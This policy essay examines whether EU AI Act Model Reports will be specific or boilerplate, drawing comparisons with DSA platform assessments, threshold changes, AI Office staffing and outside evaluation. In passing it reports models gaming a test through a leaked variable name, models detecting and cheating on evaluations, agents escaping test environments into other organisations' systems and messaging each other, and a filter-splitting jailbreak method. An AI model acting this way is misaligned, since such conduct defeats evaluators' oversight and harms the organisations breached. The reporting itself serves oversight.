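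Companies can also write new tests. In the Astra card, OpenAI introduced three for advanced biological design, using unpublished laboratory data that the model could not have memorised. It had good reason to replace at least one of the old tests, in which models had to pick the one protein in five that would bind to a target but were not told that there was only one. Some interim versions of the model worked this out because a variable name in the test environment included "single_true".

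OpenAI said the thresholds for the new tests were difficult to set. It based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to revise them. On one test, in which models predict how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals, the threshold was 0.75 and the best version of Astra scored 0.45. Readers can see that Astra scored well below the threshold, but they have little basis for judging whether OpenAI set it at the right level.

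Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which would make even a new and difficult test less reliable for predicting how they behave in use.

### Thresholds that companies rewrite

A company that writes its own thresholds can change them. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for dangerous capabilities. According to Semafor, the company dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Testing Anthropic's own model can't establish whether it has that lead.

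The thresholds have changed as well. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists two updated thresholds among the changes since its previous risk report, one for automating AI research and one for developing new biological and chemical weapons. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to an earlier change of wording, which specified that a model must replace the expertise of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification. The post argues that it made the threshold harder to reach, so readers who learn that Opus 4.8 falls short of the new threshold can't tell whether it would have reached the old one.

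A company can change a threshold without trying to evade it. Companies wrote the first thresholds when they had little experience of the models these were meant to govern, and some were probably badly drafted. But a company can let readers judge a change by reporting results against both versions. OpenAI did something similar with its retired biological design tests, publishing their results one last time alongside the new ones.

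Another solution is to have a third party set the limits. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, November 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 ways of reducing risk. Between 51% and 78% of them, depending on the type of risk, agreed that third-party limits would be effective if crossing one triggered an immediate halt. Fewer than one in twelve of the experts worked in industry. The Code did not adopt third-party limits of this kind.

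### Risks with weaker tests

How concrete a report can be depends heavily on the risk. Vanschoren described the testing of cyber capabilities as "quite mature" and found several efforts under way to test whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons. He considered tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control to be at an early stage. One of his examples for manipulation was a benchmark in which one AI model tries to persuade another to send it money. A model's success on this benchmark may reveal little about whether it could manipulate people.

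Anthropic ran into the same difficulty in September 2026. It tested how effectively a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training could plan and run a covert influence campaign in a simulation. The score fell within the range the company associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation, but it classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people.

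OpenAI faced a similar problem in biology. It suspected that two of its tests were saturated, but still treated scores above their thresholds as grounds for precaution. Anthropic disclosed its result and had an additional reason to discount it, because the test involved no real people. Even so, a threshold has little effect if the company can set aside the only result that reaches it. Given the Code's safety margin, the AI Office could reasonably ask why an inconclusive result in the Tier 2 range did not count as reaching Tier 2.

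Fundamental rights are in an even weaker position, because the four risks named in the final Code do not include risks to rights or democracy. In March 2025, eight of the politicians who negotiated the AI Act had written a letter against narrowing the draft Code. They said that letting providers decide whether to assess these risks "was never the intention" of their agreement. They wanted providers to examine, among other things, whether a model could contribute to discrimination or help someone manipulate an election.

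Tests in this area do exist. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 sets of safety evaluations, some about social bias, but warns that many cover only very specific problems and that many contain AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Anthropic tests its models for bias, political even-handedness and how they handle elections. In the Opus 5.5 card, it reported that the model scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on the election tests, but that the difference was within the margin of error.

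That sentence is specific to the model, and another tester could try to repeat the measurement. But in its summary Anthropic names no election score that would have delayed the release, although it names such thresholds for weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The tests also examine a model's answers, whereas discrimination often arises from how an organisation uses them. A model could pass a bias test and still disadvantage older applicants when thousands of employers use it to sort CVs.

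Most of the experts whom Uuk and colleagues surveyed thought that assessing a model before release would reduce such risks. At least 70% agreed in each of the survey's four areas, which included democratic processes and discrimination. The experts assumed that companies would carry out the measures well and that competent regulators would supervise them.

### A third forecast

The cards suggest that Model Reports will be concrete in some parts and boilerplate in others, an outcome between what optimists and pessimists expect. Carey comes closest to predicting this when he warns that providers will concentrate on risks they can quantify. The rest of the forecast is inferred from the cards.

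On this forecast, the sections on cyber-attacks and biological weapons would contain scores, thresholds and some unfavourable results. Those on manipulation and loss of control would also contain measurements, but the provider would more often explain why a worrying result was inconclusive. On fundamental rights, a provider might write something general enough for any company's report in any year, such as this invented sentence: "We consider potential impacts on fundamental rights throughout development and address them through our usage policies."

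The stronger sections would be similarly divided. A provider would state precisely what its model can do, because it has measured that, but less precisely how much danger it would accept. Astra's card already does this on monitoring. Strict enforcement of the Code's tiers would make this less common.

A mixed report would be hard to grade as a whole. A security specialist might find it far more informative than anything the platforms have published, while an anti-discrimination group might find the kind of vague assurances that ECNL found in the platforms' reports. A single overall score would hide that difference, as would a count of pages with test results.

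## Whether few firms and early contact with the AI Office make a difference

Two of the reasons to expect better AI reports are that the AI Office has only a few companies to supervise and that it had a year to talk to them before it could fine anyone. The Commission's experience with platforms gives a rough test of both reasons, because in 2023 it also dealt with a short list of companies and met some of them early.

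### Thirteen companies against about ten

The 19 platform services in the first DSA round belonged to 13 organisations, which is within the range of 5 to 15 providers that the Code's chairs expected. Google owned five of the services (Search, YouTube, Maps, Play and Shopping), Meta owned Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft owned LinkedIn and Bing. The other ten, AliExpress, Amazon, Apple's App Store, Booking.com, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, Twitter (now X), Wikipedia and Zalando, each had a different owner.

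According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said in October 2026 that the Commission had sent safety questions to about 10 companies with the most advanced models. This is the nearest thing to an official count of AI providers, but the true number may be a little higher. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes her in August as saying that the first requests did not go to every provider, because officials were already in close dialogue with some.

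There are 10 to 15 AI providers and 13 platform companies, so the supposed advantage of having fewer firms almost disappears. Counting products reverses it, since Carey's figure for 2025 was about 25 models, compared with 19 services.

The platform list has since grown to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*, after the Commission designated those three. The 28 are probably services, as the earlier 25 were, although Law360 calls them companies. The newcomers have three different owners, none of which was on the 2023 list, so the AI Office's list is now clearly shorter. But the length of the platform list can't explain why the first platform reports were thin, because the Commission had only 13 organisations to deal with when it received the first assessments.

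The two lists also overlap. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had services on the DSA list in 2023 and develop AI models, and Elon Musk controls both X and the AI developer xAI. Some of the staff who prepared those companies' platform reports may well work on their AI reports too. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose system cards are the best evidence for optimism, had no service on the 2023 list, so their cards may be a poor guide to what companies with several years' practice in writing for the Commission will produce.

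ChatGPT's designation should allow a more direct comparison, because the same company will be describing closely related products under both laws. OpenAI will have to publish a platform risk assessment while also sending Model Reports to the AI Office. If its platform assessment is vague and its system cards stay specific, the difference will come from what each document must contain, not from the company's habits.

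### How much the AI Office has to read

Even a few companies can produce many documents. Anthropic published at least six system cards between May and September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI together released at least three new models in September alone.

The table gives illustrative estimates of the resulting work under three sets of assumptions. The last row assumes that four officials spend ten working days on each document, including checking the samples and writing questions to the provider, and that an official works 200 days a year.

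| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| New models per provider each year | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Documents per model (first report plus updates) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Documents a year | 10 | 80 | 270 |
| Full-time readers needed | 2 | 16 | 54 |

Anthropic releases models much faster than the middle case assumes, but smaller developers release fewer. The Code also excuses providers from six-monthly updates for models that are "similarly safe or safer". Officials can read an update faster than a first report, and if updates took a quarter of the time, the middle case would need 10 readers instead of 16.

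The 19 services in the first DSA round had to produce up to 57 documents a year in total, counting risk assessments, audits and follow-up reports. The middle estimate for AI is higher, so the AI Office could have a lot to read even with few firms to supervise.

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, gives the best available breakdown of the AI Office's staff. A Commission official told her in July that the office had 145 people in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission had proposed another 38 enforcement posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI-risk non-profit, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. Touzet was probably counting only the compliance team.

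Other figures differ slightly. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in June that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit. In October, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an article from the news agency AFP in The New Indian Express, put the total at around 125. The articles do not explain the difference, which could come from vacancies, departures or a different way of counting.

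On any of these figures, the Office has enough people for the middle case if they spend much of their time reading Model Reports. That case would take sixteen readers, about two-fifths of the safety team, and the high case would take more than the whole team. The same officials also have to investigate incidents, evaluate models and answer providers' questions. According to Mondaq, the Office also supervises AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and those built into very large platforms and search engines.

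The AI Office's safety unit may run short of expertise before it runs short of staff. Virkkunen said that most of the unit has a technical background, "particularly in cybersecurity". That background suits cyber risk, for which Model Reports are likely to contain the most measurements. A cyber specialist would find it much harder to judge whether a test of biological virus design shows what a provider claims, and GovAI has already found that providers' biological evaluations are hard to compare.

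Timing is another difficulty. Platforms report once a year on a predictable date, but AI providers can submit a Model Report at launch, and competitors often launch within days of each other. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. If officials had needed ten working days for each report, they would still have been reading after customers had started using both models.

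The two laws also fund supervision differently. Article 43 of the DSA lets the Commission charge the platforms an annual fee to cover its costs. The AI Office's 38 proposed posts depend on the EU budget, where they must compete with other spending. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told AFP that the Office's staffing was nowhere near enough for the risks involved.

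To address the shortage, Touzet proposes concentrating staff on the few companies with the most capable models, starting with areas such as cyber risk, without neglecting biological risks and loss of control. A short list of providers does help here, because a supervisor that can't read everything closely can still do so for three or four developers. But a less prominent provider could then send in boilerplate for years without anyone objecting.

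### From cooperation to formal questions

Most of the large Western developers signed the Code. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI, which she calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, but that chapter is the one that requires Model Reports. Meta refused to sign. It must still meet Article 55, but it does not owe the AI Office a Model Report in the Code's format, so officials may have to request documents from Meta that the other companies submit automatically.

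The signatories have had a standing forum with their supervisor. *EU AI Act*, a guide from the accounting firm BDO, describes a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that met in January and March 2026. Companies use it to discuss difficulties in applying the Code and to comment on guidance documents. At the July meeting, just before enforcement began, the Office told signatories to use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

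Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models in the EU, calls the AI Office's approach before August "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He thinks the Office now expects providers to have used that time to prepare their documents and either sign the Code or find another way to comply.

The formal stage began three weeks after the Commission gained its powers. Mätzler writes that the AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that can't be right, because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. The 29th was a Saturday, and Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that Virkkunen posted about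 the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, which is probably where Mondaq's date came from.

Accounts also differ on what the Office asked and how many companies it asked. Euractiv and Mondaq both say that more than 30 firms received questions about copyright. But a Commission spokesman cited by Boursorama gave "more than thirty" as the total for both safety and copyright, and Virkkunen later divided the total into about 10 firms asked about safety and about 20 asked about copyright and training data. Her breakdown is the most specific and fits the spokesman's total, so it is the one to use. The relevant figure for the quality of risk reports is the roughly 10 firms asked about safety.

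The safety questions covered three main subjects. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Office wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), she told the AI Act's panel of scientific experts on 9 October that the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

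A good Model Report would already answer some of this, since it must include available reports from outside evaluators and explain whether those reports influenced the decision to release. None of the subjects Virkkunen described covers acceptance criteria, where providers have the most discretion, though that may reflect how she summarised the requests. Mätzler says providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, and those questions could cover how a company decides which risks are acceptable.

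*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported in mid-September that the requests had gone mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office, and that the Commission had not said whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that both had received requests, along with several Chinese firms, according to *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026).

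Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the Office sent formal requests because it judged those documents insufficient. Her own outlet had not verified this, and it is unclear whether the documents included Model Reports. If the account is right, two of the companies with the longest and most detailed public system cards did not satisfy the regulator when they chose what to send.

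All the companies replied. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the AI Office was still analysing the answers on 9 November. The Office had already sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the Office asked how many incidents there had been, which kinds had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed afterwards.

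The companies had been filing incident reports, as the law requires. Virkkunen said that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her explaining that sometimes the companies themselves don't know what their agents are doing.

Her complaint is the best available evidence on the quality of the documents that AI companies send the Office in confidence, and it is discouraging. Incidents should be easier to report than risks, because an incident is a definite event with a date and a victim. But each incident report covers one event, so a company could properly report every event it knew of and still leave officials to work out the total. A company also could not have reported actions by its agents that it did not know about.

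Officials had also complained about a lack of precision before then. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that had left messages for one another on a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz. Asked about the report, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take. He would not say when OpenAI's report had arrived.

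### Whether early contact raises the standard or lowers it

On the hopeful reading, early contact teaches companies what a good report contains before they form bad habits. The first platforms wrote their reports without a template or an example, and reviewers blamed much of the reports' weakness on that. AI providers have had a Code, a forum for asking about it and, by July, an explicit warning about one way of explaining away a bad result. Virkkunen said the August requests also came with guidance on how to arrange an external evaluation. A provider that follows this guidance will know what the AI Office will look for before it writes its next Model Report.

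The same meetings could also support the opposite conclusion. The companies know far more about their models than the officials do, and the Taskforce lets them comment on guidance before it appears. If a provider describes its acceptance criteria vaguely and nobody at the meeting objects, the other companies learn that vagueness is acceptable. By the time the Office has enough staff to object, it would have tolerated the practice for a year. No account of the Taskforce contains this allegation. The argument is a new application of Edelman's theory that regulators and courts gradually adopt companies' own interpretation of an unclear law.

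The evidence so far partly supports both views. Officials rejected the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered, if Euronews is right, and followed up with formal questions that carry the threat of a fine. A supervisor that had settled for a low standard would not have done that. But the Office seems to have spared some companies a formal request in August because it was already talking to them. Companies could conclude that they can talk to the Office instead of answering in writing, which would leave it without a written answer to compare with what they say a year later.

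The second reading is hard to rule out because outsiders will see at most a summary of a Model Report, so they can't tell whether the AI Office has accepted a poor one. When the Commission accepts a poor platform report, ECNL or Liberties can at least read it and complain.

The only AI Act document that outsiders can read is the summary of training data that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish. It covers copyright and transparency, not systemic risk, but it shows how companies handled a new reporting duty during the cooperative year. According to Euractiv, many gave only sketchy information and some published nothing. The August requests on copyright went to providers that had not published the required form or had not answered informal questions.

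That is close to what happened with the platforms, although here the Commission had supplied a form. The comparison with Model Reports is imperfect, because a developer that lists its training data in detail may be giving evidence to authors and publishers who want to sue it, whereas a Model Report stays with the AI Office. Still, some companies did not fill in the form even after a year of friendly contact.

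Early contact with the supervisor had already been tried with the platforms before 2025. In the summer of 2023, before their duties began, Commission officials ran voluntary "stress tests" at Twitter and TikTok to see how ready they were for the DSA. Both companies then produced assessments with the faults that reviewers later described. This suggests that meetings improve a report only if the company expects consequences for ignoring what it is told. It does not prove that contact is useless, because those visits lasted days and the AI providers had a year of contact.

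### Pressure to use the powers and pressure not to

Shortly before enforcement began, researchers and civil society organisations wrote to Virkkunen and to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. In the letter, quoted by Soares, they urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the system's credibility "depends on penalties being used in appropriate circumstances". Touzet, whose organisation was among those behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". The signatories wanted to make their point before the first decisions so that it would not look like a complaint about those decisions.

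Touzet's prediction fits what happened with the platforms, whose early reports became the model for later ones. Her window runs from the beginning of November 2026 to the beginning of February 2027. By 9 November the Commission had sent two sets of questions. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic, but in November Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as something it could open after the requests for information. She seems to have meant a formal procedure, whereas Euronews used the word more loosely.

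The Commission's language became firmer over the autumn. On 11 September, after further reports about OpenAI's agents, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen, who quotes him, notes that the Commission would normally hold a structured dialogue with the provider before ordering either step, and that the provider could offer commitments, which the Commission would then make binding. TikTok Lite's rewards programme ended in much the same way under the DSA.

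It is less certain that the Commission would do this against an American company. When it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". An EU official told AFP anonymously that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. The Commission also waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export-control orders, and the official said such a delay could happen again.

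This pressure probably matters more for recalls and large fines than for the content of reports. Asking a company how it chose its safety margin carries little political risk for the Commission, and an official can send a report back without announcing it. But a provider that thinks the pressure will stop the Commission from fining it has less reason to treat a request for more detail as urgent. Benifei wants the Commission to guarantee the Office political backing, operational independence and more staff. For reports, the political backing may matter most.

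Whether the AI Act covers testing is also disputed. Most of the summer's incidents happened during testing, and lawyers whom Constantin cites think the Act's exemption for research puts testing outside the Office's authority. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, also warned that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Regnier rejects this, and told AFP that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

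If the lawyers are right, a company could decline to answer some of the November questions, and its Model Report would matter more as a source on what went wrong before release. The dispute matters less for models that the company later sells, because the Code requires it to report on tests of those models anyway.

### When the Commission rejected a platform's assessment

A harder test of supervision is whether the Commission ever told a platform that its risk assessment was not good enough, and whether the platform's next one was better.

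The clearest case is Temu, which came under the DSA in 2024. In July 2025 the Commission announced its preliminary view that Temu had broken the law by failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products on its marketplace. It found that Temu's October 2024 assessment was inaccurate and relied on general information about the industry instead of details about Temu itself. Officials used a mystery-shopping exercise, rather than the company's word, to judge how common the problem was. Buyers posing as ordinary customers had found baby toys and small electronics that broke EU rules.

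In effect, the Commission had treated boilerplate as a possible breach of the law. This is strong evidence against the claim that the supervisor will accept any report that follows the right steps. The AI Office could follow the Commission's example, since it can test a model itself and compare the result with what the provider wrote.

Limited evidence suggests that Temu then improved. The European Board for Digital Services' second overview reprinted the sentence about non-EU traders from Temu's 2025 report, which was for the cycle in which the Commission published its criticism. The sentence is specific to Temu, and the Commission had found such specificity missing, but a single extract can't show whether the rest of the report changed.

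The Commission reached a similar preliminary view of TikTok in February 2026, this time about features that encourage compulsive use. It found that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm these features could do and had disregarded indicators such as how long minors use the app at night. TikTok's 2026 assessment is the first it could write in response, so its three earlier reports cannot show whether the finding had any effect.

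In X's case the failing may be more basic. Help Net Security reports that the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images, and possibly child sexual abuse material, appeared on X through its AI tool, Grok. One question is whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions to the service, as Article 34 requires for changes with a critical impact. TikTok Lite was a similar case. A regulator can find a missing assessment by checking dates, which takes much less knowledge of the service than judging whether an assessment is poor.

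The Commission is still asking platforms basic questions. On 2 December 2026 it sent requests to Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), it asked whether they had assessed the risks, including the risk of fuelling gender-based violence. The DSA has required every platform to assess risks related to gender-based violence since 2023. The apps are newer than that requirement, but a sufficiently specific report on Google Play or the App Store would have made the question unnecessary.

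These cases suggest that the Commission can recognise an empty assessment and is willing to say so, but does so rarely and slowly. Its preliminary findings on Temu came nine months after Temu's assessment. A marketplace changes little in that time, so Temu could still use the criticism. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. If the AI Office also took nine months to reject a poor Model Report on it, the rejection would come in February 2027, when Anthropic would already have published cards for at least five newer releases and most customers would have stopped using Opus 4.8. The criticism could still improve Anthropic's next report, provided the Office addressed the Framework behind all those releases as well as the report on Opus 4.8.

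## Who besides the regulator can tell an empty report from a sound one

The DSA made companies publish their platform reports, which is why optimists and pessimists agree on what was wrong with them. Anyone can compare Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram, so ECNL could show that Meta had used almost the same passage in both. If only officials had been able to read the reports, the public would know them mainly through the Board's first overview, which did not evaluate any company's compliance.

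Full Model Reports go only to the AI Office, so they could have the same faults as the platform reports without any outsider noticing. A lack of public criticism would not show that they were any better.

### What the Code makes public

The Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a signatory to give the AI Office its Model Report with no redactions except those that national security laws require. The Office must then keep the report confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act. The public gets a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Code does not say who decides what is necessary, so in practice the provider decides first. It also sets no deadline for publishing the summary.

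The summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment's results and of the safeguards. The provider may remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The imaginary provider from earlier, whose model broke into 9 of 40 test networks when the limit was 6, could therefore publish the sentence "We tested the model's ability to attack computer networks and restricted access in proportion to the risk."

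That sentence is boilerplate, although the full report behind it is not. A provider with an empty report could publish the same sentence, so readers can't tell from such a vague summary what the AI Office received. A detailed summary shows that the full report contains at least that much detail.

System cards partly fill this gap for Anthropic and OpenAI. But the Code does not require providers to publish them, and a company that shortened its card would still comply.

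### Whether confidentiality makes companies more candid

Confidentiality could also make the reports better, because a company that writes only for officials does not have to worry that a journalist will quote its worst result, a rival will copy its methods, or a criminal will learn which safeguard failed. This argument is a reconstruction, but it is a natural reply to the complaint about secrecy.

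The best reason for secrecy is that criminals could use the details, and it applies more to AI developers than to platforms. A report might explain that testers got past a filter by splitting a forbidden request into six harmless-looking questions. An official could use that detail to check the claim, but an attacker could also try the same method. By contrast, YouTube could have put its number of reversed moderation decisions in its risk assessment without helping attackers.

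But confidentiality does not protect a company from the AI Office, which can fine it. A provider that admits a weakness to the Office gets nothing like the legal protection that improved the American disclosures Nelson and Pritchard studied.

The best evidence would come from comparing a company's public and confidential accounts of the same test. If companies are more candid in confidence, the confidential account should include failed safeguards, unfavourable scores and exact limits that the public system card omits. If confidentiality merely hides poor work, the confidential account may be longer but will be no more specific. The AI Office can make this comparison whenever a provider publishes a system card, but outsiders can't because they see only the public account.

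The platform reports allow a rough version of the same test, because the Commission received them without the public redactions. Reich and Calabrese understood the two versions to be very close, which suggests that the companies were not much franker with officials than with the public. But the companies knew they would have to publish most of the text, so they may have written all of it with the public in mind.

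The assessments from 2023 are a little more useful, because the Commission did not require the first platforms to publish them. TikTok, X and Snap released theirs anyway, and reviewers found much the same faults in them as in later reports. This is only weak evidence against the candour argument, because the companies may have expected that they would have to publish, and any company that had written a frank assessment had good reason not to release it.

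TikTok's silence about its own staff's doubts over screen-time tools is more revealing, because it suggests that the company was franker internally than with its regulator. One omission can't establish a motive, but it fits the view that companies are cautious with any reader who can punish them, whether or not the report is public. Virkkunen's complaint that the Commission lacked a full picture of OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents, despite the companies' confidential reports, is also consistent with this view.

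### Why audits did not prevent weak platform reports

The platforms' auditors had far more access than any critic, because the DSA entitles auditors to see a company's data and visit its premises. An auditor could have asked TikTok to estimate how much illegal content remained after its removals. Despite this access, the risk assessments changed little in substance over three rounds.

Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025) found that there was no consistent way to evaluate the quality of these audits. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell a demanding audit from a lenient one, so they can't easily rely on the audits to judge the risk reports. Interface recommends a clear framework for audits, and independent monitoring that measures impact as well as procedure.

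The most likely reason audits did not prevent weak assessments is that auditors check whether a company complied with the law, and Article 34 does not specify how to measure a risk or how much risk is too much. An auditor can confirm that TikTok covered all four areas on time and counted its removals correctly, and still approve a report that contains nothing useful about the remaining illegal content. Auditors did better with more concrete duties, as in LinkedIn's case, because an auditor can find obstacles to user complaints by trying to file one.

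The company also chooses and pays its auditor. And since the company has already finished the assessment being audited, the audit can improve only the next one.

AI providers do not face a compulsory yearly audit of this kind. The Code mentions outside auditors among those who may check a provider's risk management, but only "if available". An auditor of Model Reports would have a better standard to apply than the platforms' auditors had, at least where a provider had written a measurable limit into its Framework. If the limit were 6 and the model scored 9, the auditor could ask how the provider justified the release. With a limit such as "material assistance to a skilled attacker", the auditor would be no better placed than the platforms' auditors were.

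### Outside tests of the model

The Code relies mainly on outside evaluators who test the model, rather than auditors who review the company's paperwork. One of the exceptions is for a provider that searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of an early search is a public call for applicants lasting 20 business days.

The evaluators must not depend on the provider financially or be managed by it, and they must receive adequate access, information and time. The provider must explain in the Model Report why it chose them, or justify having none. The evaluators can tell the AI Office directly what access they received, so officials do not have to rely on the provider's account.

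An evaluator does not have to see the Model Report, so it may be unable to say whether the report is vague. But the provider must attach any available evaluation report, as far as confidentiality allows. If the provider wrote that its model's "cyber capabilities remain within manageable bounds" and the attached report recorded 9 break-ins, an official would see what the provider had left out. The Code leaves the evaluator in control of its findings, and if the evaluator published them, the public would see the omission too.

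But there may not be enough evaluators. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an association of leading AI developers, says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that a lack of technical standards leads to inconsistent research designs. Some of the association's members could benefit from the Code's exception for providers that cannot find an evaluator. But the AI Office can fairly easily check a provider's claim that it found none. If most providers have found someone to test their models for cyber risk, one that has not will need a good explanation.

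Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret from the companies whose models they test. An evaluator who tests a model over the company's own connection reveals the questions to the company, which could keep them and prepare its next model for the same test. The Code forbids providers to store or analyse these questions without permission, but evaluators can do little to check that they comply. Evaluators could avoid the problem by running the model on their own machines, but companies almost never give them a copy.

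MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in August in which the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see, while Google kept its own assets hidden from AVERI. The trial used hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies which software is running on it. MINT Lab notes that the trial left some things unverified and still required some trust in Google. If the method becomes routine, providers will find it harder to argue that letting outsiders check a result would expose their secrets.

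An outside laboratory's check would not help with models that recognise a test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that models increasingly cheat and work out when someone is evaluating them. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, it may do so for the laboratory as well as for the company. The laboratory's agreement would then show that the company had reported its result honestly, but not that the result reliably predicted how the model would behave in use.

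### Who had access in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models and publishes some of its findings, is one of the outsiders best equipped to contradict a company. But the Code gives it no right of access to models, and in September 2026 it lacked access to some of the most important ones.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first, though it gave similar American bodies access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model.

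Three weeks later, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico's sources said the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this to ITPro by publication. OpenAI did not withhold every model from AISI, which had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The American authorities give readers in Europe little help in judging these reports. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the US government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research. A company can therefore say truthfully that government experts tested its model, while nobody outside the company and the American government learns what they found. Two former officials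 told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget.

A provider must still give the AI Office its Model Report. The Code permits redactions that national security laws require, but an informal request from the White House does not meet that condition. If American law restricted such information, even the AI Office could receive an incomplete report.

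Later in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much larger offer in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing the company to embedding outside evaluators in its work. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could know which tests the company ran, which it dropped and when it changed a limit. That would make it much easier to spot a report that omitted an awkward result, provided the company let the evaluator read the report and speak about it.

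But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. Martino Lena contrasts Anthropic's pledge with its refusal, only days earlier, to give AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, she writes, but regulators should not have to depend on a company's good faith or on commercial incentives that happen to favour safety.

Hungary wants governments to make such access compulsory. According to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), the Hungarian government published an informal paper in October proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. The experts would join companies during development and testing, assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop work on a dangerous model. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, said in December that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough.

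Press accounts of the proposal differ slightly. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* says independent evaluators would have to be present in laboratories, while Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* says they would have security clearance and try to anticipate incidents. Finland and Estonia have more modestly asked that Europe build its own capacity to evaluate the most advanced models.

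A team inside the laboratory could test rigorously for boilerplate by comparing the Model Report with what the company did. But the team would presumably answer to EU authorities and work under strict secrecy, so Hungary's plan would help the regulator recognise an empty report more than it would help the public find out whether the regulator had accepted one.

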